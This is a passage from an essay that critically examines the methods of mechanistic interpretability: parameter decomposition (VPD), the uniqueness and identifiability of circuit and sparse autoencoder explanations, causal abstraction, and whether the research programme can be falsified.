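The weaker test also accepts decompositions that have nothing to do with the network. Take a network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and data that contain only three inputs. Give each input its own part with a weight of 2, and add a leftover part with a weight of −4. The four parts add up to 2, each is as simple as possible, and on every input one part alone gives the right answer, but the decomposition is just a table of the data. It fails the stricter test, because removing the leftover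 and only one of the other unneeded parts leaves weights that add up to 4, which doubles the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues give a general version of this example. They add that the stricter requirement lets researchers combine explanations, because the parts that matter for one input can stay in place without invalidating the explanation of another.

### Searching for the worst ablation

Nobody can test every combination of subcomponents to remove, because the model has nearly 10,000 in use and almost all of them are supposed to be unimportant on a typical token. An earlier version of the method removed random amounts of random subcomponents. VPD also uses an optimiser to search for the combination that does the most damage.

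Suppose, for example, that 50 unimportant parts each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged, and removing each with a probability of one half typically shifts it by about 0.5. But an optimiser that removes only the 50 negative parts shifts it by 5. Random tests can miss this large vulnerability because the small effects tend to cancel out.

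But the example also shows why the search can be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits produce a little interference, and an optimiser can add it all up in one direction even if the decomposition is correct. To limit this when they evaluate a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimiser use the same ablation on a whole batch of text, so it has to exploit flaws that recur across many inputs. They admit they do not know how much robustness a good decomposition should have.

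### What VPD achieved

On average, 205 subcomponents mattered at each token, or 2.1% of those in use. The quality of the reconstruction depends on what remains in the model:

| What remains | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
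| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the share of its original training after which the model performed equally well. With only the important subcomponents, the loss rises by 0.23, so the model gives the correct next token about 21% less probability on (geometric) average. This undoes most of what the model gained from training, though the increase seems modest given that 98% of the parts were removed. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a share of 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE of 16 million features, but warn that such comparisons across models are rough.

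They deliberately did not train on the reconstruction score for only the important subcomponents. They say that training on it would make the score almost perfect without capturing more of the model's computation. A good reconstruction is therefore necessary but not sufficient for capturing that computation.

VPD achieved better reconstruction than conventionally trained transcoders at the same sparsity, under three different ways of counting active parts. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained for the final output, as VPD is, and the best of them beat VPD in their own condition. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition, without the sudden failures seen in the transcoders.

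The search for damaging ablations gave worse results. Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far the ablated model's predictions were from the original model's, with 0 meaning identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would score at most about 10.8, so ablating supposedly unimportant parts can make the predictions much worse than uniform guessing. Interference may account for part of this, but Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is achievable, which suggests they don't attribute it all to an unfair test.

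Some subcomponents still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, and nobody has a general measure of how simple a part is. VPD's attribution graphs record how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so no one could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### Six parts or 150

In the online edition of the same paper, Braun, Clive-Griffin, Sharkey and their co-authors (2026) study how the model continues "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction when everything else is removed, and found six. These form a neat explanation in which one pathway carries information about gender from "princess" and another detects "lost" and prepares for a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, and the model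 also continues "The lady lost" correctly.

By the usual standard for circuits, this is an excellent result. But when the optimiser could restore any of the other subcomponents in any amount, the probability fell below 0.0005. When Braun and colleagues required the circuit to withstand such changes from the start, they needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the optimiser could lower the probability to 0.443. They conclude that the six are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress the pathways that would predict other words. They think the same problem probably affects much of the research on circuits, because it relies on removing everything outside the circuit at once.

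Another example from Braun and colleagues suggests that the problem is not an artefact of the optimiser. The model completes "< u , v" with ">", at a probability of 0.547. In the original model, removing the subcomponents that write attention layer 1's output at the last position lowered the probability to 0.015. Braun and colleagues then made the same removal in their robust graph of 158 subcomponents. With everything outside the graph also removed, as in the usual test, the probability stayed at about 1. When the optimiser chose how much of the rest to restore, the probability fell to 0.021. This is close to the original model's result, so the usual test missed a contribution that the model depends on.

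VPD can also localise behaviour that is spread over several attention heads. In the second of the model's four layers, one head directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and researchers would ordinarily call it a previous-token head. Braun and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that produces this behaviour in several heads at once. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, but removing other subcomponents of the same matrix did not. A study that ablated heads one at a time could have found that the behaviour is spread over several heads but missed that it is localised in the weights.

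They also edited a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as a colon, so that the model predicted "o" for the mouth. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and they concede that they picked a favourable case. As with the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, success does not prove that the model's knowledge of emoticons is stored in the edited subcomponent. A part that detects the eyes would be a good place to intervene even if other parts normally choose the mouth.

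### Is modularity tested or presupposed?

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no strong preconceptions about what a mechanism is, but they assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Without this "modularity", they write, networks "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". They regard parts that meet all four requirements as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, though a footnote adds that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* makes the stronger claim that parts with these properties are "real, computational structure".

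VPD presupposes modularity in the sense that training always rewards low importance. For any network, the method returns subcomponents and a count of how many are active, but it never returns a verdict that the network is not modular.

The scores can still count for or against the assumption that the model is modular. If every weight mattered on every token, VPD would have needed most of its subcomponents each time or reconstructed the model badly. It needed 2.1% of them, for a rise of 0.23 in the loss, which is evidence that the model is modular to some degree. The strength of this evidence depends on how a network without modules would score. Earlier work with related methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, so parameter decomposition can find modules when they exist. A severe test would also apply VPD to networks built without modules and check that it scores badly.

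It would also need a threshold, set in advance, for how much damage from ablation is too much. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations people want to perform are unlikely to cause trouble. That is sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but it is too lenient as a test of modularity, because users with modest aims could accept a decomposition that misdescribes the network.

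Their remark about modularity is also too strong, because parts can have different functions even when all of them are used on every input. The previous-token pair matters on more than 96% of tokens, and Braun and colleagues could still identify it and say what it does. The compiled transformer that calculates the proportion of x's runs the same short program on every input, and its parts are known because people wrote them. VPD, however, does need parts to matter at different times, because it separates them largely by when they matter. If VPD failed on a network, the network might be impossible to decompose, or its parts might all be in use all the time.

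## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Sparse autoencoders and VPD return a decomposition of any network, and a search for circuits usually finds one. Good scores do not show that the result is correct. Several incompatible explanations of the same network might pass the same tests, in which case researchers need a way to choose between them. The method might also find an explanation in anything, including a network that has learned nothing, so researchers need to test it on cases where it should fail.

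Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions could in principle single out one value for it. If y = (a + b)x, data on x and y can fix the sum a + b but not a and b separately, because a = 1 and b = 4 fit exactly as well as a = 2 and b = 3. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations in interpretability are identifiable, meaning that the field's own criteria allow only one explanation of a given behaviour.

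### Where first, or what first

An explanation of a network specifies what algorithm it runs and where each step happens. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers can start with either the algorithm or the locations.

In the *where-then-what* strategy, researchers first isolate a circuit and then work out what algorithm it implements, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification. They judge the result by two criteria. Circuit error measures how far the circuit's outputs depart from the network's. Mapping consistency requires that a fixed translation from activations to the algorithm's values be correct at every step.

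In the *what-then-where* strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its variables. Their criterion is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They replace the activations that supposedly hold a variable with their values from another input, make the same replacement in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. IIA is the proportion of replacements after which the outputs agree.

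An invented network shows how the criteria differ. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs a and b | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1, so it looks like an AND gate. If any positive value of h₁ counts as true, h₁ is an OR gate. If only the value 2 counts as true, h₁ is another AND gate, but mapping consistency rules this out because both neurons would then be false for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), for which the network gives different answers.

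Even with h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND, two rules fit the output neuron, "h₁ and not h₂" and "exactly one of h₁ and h₂". They differ only when h₁ is false and h₂ is true, which no input produces. Both explanations therefore have zero circuit error and perfect mapping consistency.

An interchange intervention distinguishes the two rules. The researcher runs the network on 1 and 1, but gives h₁ the value it has on 0 and 0. Now h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1 and y is −2, which counts as false. This result fits "h₁ and not h₂" but not "exactly one". A claim about which gate the neuron implements covers all four combinations of its inputs, so the result counts against "exactly one" even though the network never encounters this combination in normal use.

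### Counting the explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on XOR and similar functions so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports 85 circuits in this network that reproduce XOR perfectly. Each circuit has about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates on average, for a total of 45,543. This total counts pairs of a circuit and an interpretation, not different algorithms the network might be running. An overview diagram also shows a count of 25 abstractions with exact grounding, but the paper does not explain how this relates to the larger total.

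Méloux and colleagues tested the what-then-where strategy with two candidate algorithms and found 159 minimal mappings with perfect IIA. A minimal mapping uses no more of the network than it needs. Because these mappings are different ways to place only two algorithms in one network, the result is more troubling for localisation than for the choice of algorithm, though Méloux and colleagues also found that more than one algorithm could align with the same network.

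How bad this is depends on when two explanations count as the same. If one calls a neuron OR, and another calls it NOR and reverses the meaning of its output, they differ only in notation. The field has no agreed rule for such cases. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation, and they study when two models share an interpretation. The large totals are therefore a poor measure of how much the explanations disagree, but they do show that passing these tests is weak evidence that an explanation is the only correct one.

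### Do larger networks have fewer explanations?

XOR needs only two hidden neurons, as the invented network shows, so a network with six can contain redundant parts. The problem persisted when Méloux and colleagues used larger networks, trained for longer, added noise or trained on several tasks at once. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examined the conditions more closely, also in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, which is disappointing because much of the field relies on sparsity to find the right parts. Simpler tasks led to a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits.

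Nobody can list every explanation in a language model, but researchers can check whether a search returns the same circuit each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The search found circuits with different structures that were functionally interchangeable. It had picked different members of one set of equivalent circuits, but a researcher could easily have concluded that the model has a special circuit for each type of input.

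*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analytic choices, including some about how to measure faithfulness, and found that its circuits were not interchangeable. The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things, but they have opposite implications. Interchangeable circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism in the model, whereas circuits that aren't interchangeable behave differently somewhere, so at least some of them must misdescribe what the model does there.

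How unique a circuit is also depends on the question the model is given. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of groups of neurons that a researcher might report as the cause of an answer, using pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is plausible, since many different small changes can alter an answer when the model is close to giving another one. Researchers can therefore measure how unique a circuit is and report that with the circuit.

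### Dictionaries that disagree

*Position* identifies several assumptions about uniqueness that SAE researchers rely on but seldom state: that the SAE recovers the model's true features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them, that these features are atomic (not made of simpler ones), and that the dictionary includes every feature that matters causally.

Feature splitting was the first sign that a network might not have one correct decomposition. When Bricken and colleagues trained a small SAE on their one-layer transformer, they found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three: one mainly for the letters, one for the digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Both dictionaries are right about when their features are active, but how many base64 features the model appears to have depends on the dictionary size, which the researcher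 chose.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features in the smaller SAE, but others improved its reconstruction by adding information it lacked, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. They also trained an SAE on the feature directions of another SAE. A feature for Einstein decomposed into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, so the features of a larger SAE are not atomic.

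The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors, so a short, readable sum is only a hint that the model treats the terms separately. To confirm that it does, researchers would have to show that changing the "Germany" part of the Einstein feature changes the model's answers about his nationality but not those about his profession. If the later layers respond only to the whole feature, it is a good unit for explaining what the model does.

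Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, with the same dictionary size, and changed only the random initialisation between runs. With SAEs of about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than a popular type that keeps a fixed number of the most active features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites Leask and colleagues for the view that SAE features, considered as mechanisms, are underdetermined.

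A defender could reply that the model has far more than 131,000 features and that each run finds a different part of the true list. This reply is testable. If it is right, a much larger dictionary should contain most of the features from both runs, and runs with larger dictionaries should eventually agree. If they keep disagreeing, the choice of features depends more on how the SAE was trained than on the model.

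### Matching any network to any algorithm

The worry that a method might find an explanation in anything is clearest in the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that intervening on either has corresponding effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with two neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when x₁ and x₂ are equal, and exactly one is positive otherwise, so the pair can stand for a single variable, "x₁ equals x₂".

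The variables a trained network uses seldom correspond to separate sets of neurons. In earlier work, Atticus Geiger and others trained a network on hierarchical equality, a task in which it must judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They could not find the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" in any sets of neurons, but found them after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. A rotation is one kind of *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as new variables. To intervene, researchers apply the map, replace one of the new variables, reverse the map and let the network continue.

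Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map must be a rotation or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
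- In every layer, some activations produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are suitably ordered, to fit the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the map can recover the input from the activations. Under the third, it can substitute activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to give different inputs different activations and turn the substituted activations into an output.

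"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that gives the right answers for the task. The theorem implies that perfect IIA is not enough to determine how a network adds, because every correct method of addition would also get a perfect score with some map.

Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but admit that the second and third sometimes fail. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so they also tested whether one could be learned. On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps found the relevant variables in the earlier layers of a three-layer network but did much worse in the third. Flexible nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher using linear maps would therefore have localised the equality judgements in the earlier layers, a pattern that disappears with nonlinear maps.

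They also tested Pythia models on the task of naming the indirect object. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger of the four models shown, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps achieved perfect IIA with randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the model can do the task and these untrained models could not.

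A third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which first copies one of the inputs, scored only about 50% with every type of map, probably because the nonlinear maps were too small. IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. The map had learned to handle particular names, so it did not show how a model handles names in general.

Geiger and colleagues see this theorem as a stronger version of an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that if implementing a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any object implements almost any computation. John Searle made a similar point in 1992. Later philosophers hoped to block such arguments by adding requirements about causes and parts. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that these requirements are not enough unless the mapping is also restricted.

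### Random networks as controls

Researchers can check whether a method finds explanations in any network by applying it to one that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps by resetting a network's weights. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) did it for SAEs by training them on Pythia models with random weights. They used another language model to label the features and score the labels. In many of their comparisons, the SAEs for random and trained models scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction.

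A transformer with random weights still receives real text and usually gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to "dog". That direction is real, but it reflects the input rather than anything the model learned. A high average score therefore cannot show that an SAE has found learned computation. A score of 0.80 on a trained model would be impressive if random models scored 0.50, but would mean little if they scored 0.78. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random baselines, together with measures of how abstract the features are.

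*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose first author is also Méloux, is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity in response. They had tested thousands of small regions, and the activity vanished when they corrected for the number of tests. Méloux and his co-authors argue that probes, SAEs and even causal methods produce similar artefacts in random networks. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, such as the hypothesis that a random network would yield an equally good explanation.

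A random control makes a test more severe in Mayo's sense, because it shows how easily the method succeeds when the explanation is false. But it cannot distinguish between explanations that all do much better on the trained network than on random ones, as all 85 XOR circuits might.

### Permitting only simple maps

An obvious response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. Because linear maps can fail, they can serve as a test. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they came close to perfect IIA only when the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's improvement at the task. The most flexible nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

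Later layers can also read linear codes easily, and Geiger and colleagues say there is no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. However, researchers who use only linear maps would be unlikely to find one. Small recurrent networks can use magnitude codes, which a linear map would miss. A method that assumes linearity cannot provide much evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think their results favour linear representation, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even these maps may learn some of the task.

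Geiger and colleagues do not think that implementation requires linear maps. They describe a circuit for hierarchical equality that has only two inner variables:

D₁ = "the first pair matches"
D₂ = "the two pairs are alike", calculated directly from all four inputs.

The circuit outputs D₂. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same truth value. A suitable map therefore turns this circuit into the usual algorithm, which judges each pair separately and compares the results. The corresponding interventions are awkward because changing the judgement about the first pair also means rewriting the rule for D₂.

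They accept that the circuit implements the usual algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives complete control over it in principle. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the system does in new cases. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgements. She should also manage with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A gerrymandered map gives no reason to expect this. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help to predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

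Prediction on new inputs is a better test than linearity, because it does not assume that networks encode information in a particular way. The maps that aligned an algorithm with untrained models would have been much less convincing if Sutter and colleagues had evaluated them only on new names. Linear maps can also overfit, so they should face the same test. However, even this test does not guarantee a single correct explanation, because two explanations may make the same predictions about every new case researchers try.

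### Preferring the shorter description

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. The minimum description length principle makes this precise by counting the bits needed to state an explanation and to correct its errors. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply it to networks:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour.

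They set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it. If they minimised the sum of length and error, a very short explanation could compensate for many errors. The limit applies to each part of the network separately, so errors in different parts cannot cancel out.

This approach gives a possible answer to feature splitting. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, trained different kinds of SAE on images of handwritten digits. A dictionary of whole memorised digits is long but describes an image with very few features, while a dictionary of tiny fragments is short but needs many features per image. The shortest descriptions overall used features for line segments. The dictionary's size then follows from minimising the overall description length, and is no longer just the researcher's choice.

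Length depends on the language, though. XOR has at least two natural algorithms:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

With separate gates for AND, OR and NOT, the first algorithm needs four gates and the second needs five. If the only gates are OR and a combined gate for "and not", the second needs three and the first needs four, because "a and b" has to be built from two combined gates, as "a and not (a and not b)". The second algorithm is now the shorter one, although neither the algorithms nor the network has changed. The choice of language matters less for long explanations, because translating from one language to another adds a fixed length, but many useful explanations are short.

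Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the length of an explanation also depends on the person interpreting the network. They divide an explanation into a description of the parts and their connections, whose length depends only on the network, and an account of how those parts relate to concepts the interpreter already has. Shortening the first can lengthen the second, for example if a few complicated nonlinear parts replace many simple linear ones. Their compression method is certain to shorten the whole explanation only if parts that are shorter to describe are also easier to interpret. They build the hope that this is true into their measure of length, and they say that the search for a simpler description will fail for any network where it is false.

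The shortest explanation may also be false. Training rewards a network for good predictions, not for using the shortest algorithm, and a network with redundant circuits has a longer true description than one without them. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to learn compressible solutions, which supports brevity as a heuristic for choosing which explanation to test first. Absorption shows the risk of relying on brevity beyond that, because an SAE can lower its loss by giving a feature misleading exceptions.

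### Passing several tests at once

Méloux and colleagues suggest using stricter criteria, or several different kinds at once. In the invented XOR network, for example, two rules for the output neuron remained after applying circuit error and mapping consistency, and one interchange intervention eliminated one of them. Similarly, VPD's stricter ablations rule out a decomposition that merely lists the data.

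An additional test helps only if it can rule out an explanation that passed the others. If three tests all measure whether a circuit reproduces the final output, a false circuit that passes one is likely to pass the other two. It would be better to combine tests that compare the explanation with the network's intermediate values, intervene on the network, and check predictions on new inputs.

Too many requirements can also rule out every candidate, as happens when a network contains redundant copies of a circuit. None of the four circuits from trained models passed all three of the ideal tests that Shi and colleagues devised. Researchers could relax the criteria until exactly one circuit passes, but it would then be unique only because of the criteria they chose. They can reasonably combine tests only if they choose the combination in advance and accept that several circuits, or none, may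 pass.

### Pluralism and rivals at the same level

Williams and colleagues question the premise that a network must have "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real. Neuroscientists can treat a neuron's firing as a single activity when explaining a brain circuit, and as a whole mechanism when explaining how ion channels produce it. Williams and colleagues recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often requires several models for different purposes. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context.

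Pluralism is a good answer to feature splitting. A dictionary with one base64 feature may be enough to detect encoded text, while a dictionary with three may be better for predicting the next character, and neither has to be the true one. Pluralism also explains why Leask and colleagues could suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

Pluralism about levels and purposes is a weaker reply to the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues anticipated it and fixed both the goal of the explanation and the way of simplifying the network. The rival explanations in each of their searches all describe the same small network in terms of logic gates, for the same purpose, so pluralism gives no way to choose between them.

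Some of these rivals may not conflict. Two explanations may differ only in notation. Two circuits may be redundant copies, and a complete account of the network should then include both. But "h₁ and not h₂" and "exactly one of h₁ and h₂" conflict, because they predict different results when a researcher changes h₁. After that experiment, a pluralist has no reason to keep both. There was a fact about the network to discover, but the earlier tests were too weak to distinguish the two explanations.

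Other rival decompositions might make the same predictions for every input and every permitted intervention. No experiment could then show that only one of them was correct. Méloux and colleagues recognise that this makes no difference to researchers who want to predict or control the network, but they think it matters if the goal is understanding. It also matters to a realist who believes in one true algorithm. She can keep that belief, but she cannot cite a successful test of one rival as evidence for it. The claim that only one rival is correct cannot be refuted, but each rival explanation can be, because its predictions can still fail.

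Pluralism also makes failures easier to excuse, because a decomposition that fails for one purpose may still be good for another. When SAE probes did badly, defenders replied that SAEs are for discovery. That reply is consistent with pluralism, but SAEs then need to be tested on discovery.

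## Whether the research programme learns from its failures

Researchers who can always change the purpose of a decomposition, or the kind of part it contains, never have to conclude that a network has no useful parts. That freedom invites a charge against the whole field:

1. When one kind of part failed, researchers changed the kind of part and kept decomposition. They moved from neurons to directions, then to SAE features, and then to components of the weights.
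2. Nobody has named a result that would make them give decomposition up.
3. People who would keep a claim whatever the results are not testing it.
4. So researchers are not testing whether neural networks decompose into parts with functions.

Premise 1 is roughly right as history. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by elsiejang1, reports that Lee Sharkey, who helped to develop parameter decomposition, gave a similar account in June 2025. He used the terms of Thomas Kuhn, a historian who described sciences as working within a shared framework until unexplained results pile up and cause a crisis. In his account, polysemantic neurons ended a first wave of research, and problems with SAEs brought a second wave into crisis. Both waves stayed within a framework that interpretability had inherited from computational neuroscience. Sharkey thought this inheritance somewhat unfortunate,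 because decades of work within the framework had not explained how brains compute.

But changing the parts is a fault only if the change leads to no new predictions. Wernicke also changed the parts when he divided language between two areas, and this led to a successful prediction.

Premise 2 is false of particular kinds of part. For example, Elhage and colleagues said in advance which result in toy models would refute the superposition hypothesis. But someone who accepts that condition can still move on to another kind of part, so the condition does not answer the charge. A better reply is that the Redwood Research team left interpretability after its causal scrubbing results, and Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. Neither team seems to have announced a threshold beforehand, so their decisions show that results can change researchers' minds, but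 they don't establish which results should.

The usual objection to premise 3 is that decomposition is a strategy, not a claim. A prospector who finds no gold in one valley and tries the next is not protecting a theory from refutation. But if she tells investors that there is gold in these hills, every empty valley counts against her claim. Interpretability researchers treat decomposition as a strategy when it fails, but when it succeeds, some of them describe its products as the network's real structure. Anyone who answers the charge by calling decomposition a strategy cannot also present decomposability as a finding.

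No experiment could refute the bare claim that a network has some decomposition, because nobody can list all the kinds of part that a network might have. The more specific claims that neurons, or single directions, are the universal units can be refuted, since researchers tested both and found exceptions.

### What each change of unit predicted

We can apply Lakatos's criterion to each change of unit in turn.

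| What failed | What replaced it | New prediction | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, because many respond to unrelated things | Directions | A linear probe can read an Othello board if it looks for "mine" and "opponent's" instead of black and white | Yes |
| Directions found by standard statistical methods, which cannot return more directions than dimensions | SAE features | Changing a feature affects the model more than other changes of the same size; wider SAEs settle on one set of features | The first held in a preliminary test; there is little sign of the second |
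| Single directions, because the days of the week form a circle | Small subspaces | Moving the representation to another day's place on the circle changes the answer to match | Yes, in two models |
| SAE features, because they split, have hidden exceptions and did poorly on practical tasks | Parameter components | Removing unimportant components in any combination leaves the output unchanged; features form shapes such as circles because a mechanism needs them | The first held only in part; the second was untested when Sharkey proposed it |

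Jack Lindsey tested SAE features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In a four-layer transformer, he set the activation of one feature at a time to zero or to twice its value and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Random directions are an easy comparison because the model may hardly use them, so he also tried more structured changes of the same size. The results generally favoured the features. They could have been unfavourable, since an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations and its training does not reward finding directions that later layers use.

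The last prediction in the table could become the best of them. Superposition explains why features might overlap, but not why the days of the week should form a circle. Sharkey explains the circle by proposing that some mechanism in the weights does cyclic arithmetic on the days. If he is right, researchers should be able to find that mechanism, and removing it should make the model worse at sums such as "two days after Monday" while leaving its other knowledge about Monday intact. Sharkey says the methods were not yet scalable enough to show that they solved such problems.

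The table makes the programme look more successful than a full record would, because anyone who picks one or two predictions for each change tends to remember the ones that succeeded. A fair score would need a list of predictions that researchers wrote down at the time. The changes also overlapped. *Zoom In* already described features as directions in 2020, and people still study single attention heads.

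Claims that *some* of a network works in a certain way, for example that some features are directions, have done well, but they have done badly when extended to the whole network. The programme looks progressive as a search for parts that explain something, although its attempts to explain everything have mostly replaced one kind of part with another and still left some of the network unexplained.

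### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case for giving up

That remainder is central to the most sweeping criticism of the field. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a "flawed foundational assumption". They say the field only assumes that there are processes behind an AI's reasoning that humans can grasp. In their view, neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and nonlinearly, and scientists study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for instance, do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere.

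They also argue that if an advanced model had an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less.

This counts against the hope of explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but not against explaining one behaviour, or a general procedure that the model applies to many stored facts. One sentence can explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory with a million entries.

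Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. He may be right about pedestrians, but a short rule can be hard to guess, like the Fourier transform that a small transformer used for modular addition.

Their point about exceptions is stronger. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and a short explanation will leave those cases out. Dangerous behaviour often occurs in such cases. The indirect-object circuit, which is unfaithful on many individual prompts, and absorption in SAEs both support this point.

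Finally, they review the field's record and conclude that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, from 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences. In another, from 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to handle a certain task. The components did worse when the team slightly changed the format of the questions.

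This record is a reason to doubt that the strategy is worth the effort, but it conflicts with the charge of unfalsifiability. In both examples, researchers made a claim about particular parts, tested it on new inputs and reported that it failed or held only partly, which they would not have done if they could explain away every result.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want mechanistic interpretability to receive fewer resources, though they do not ask researchers to abandon it. They also want people who plan for AI safety to assume that it will not succeed. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more honest. In support, they point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because backup components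 can produce the same result in a network whose parts have distinct functions.

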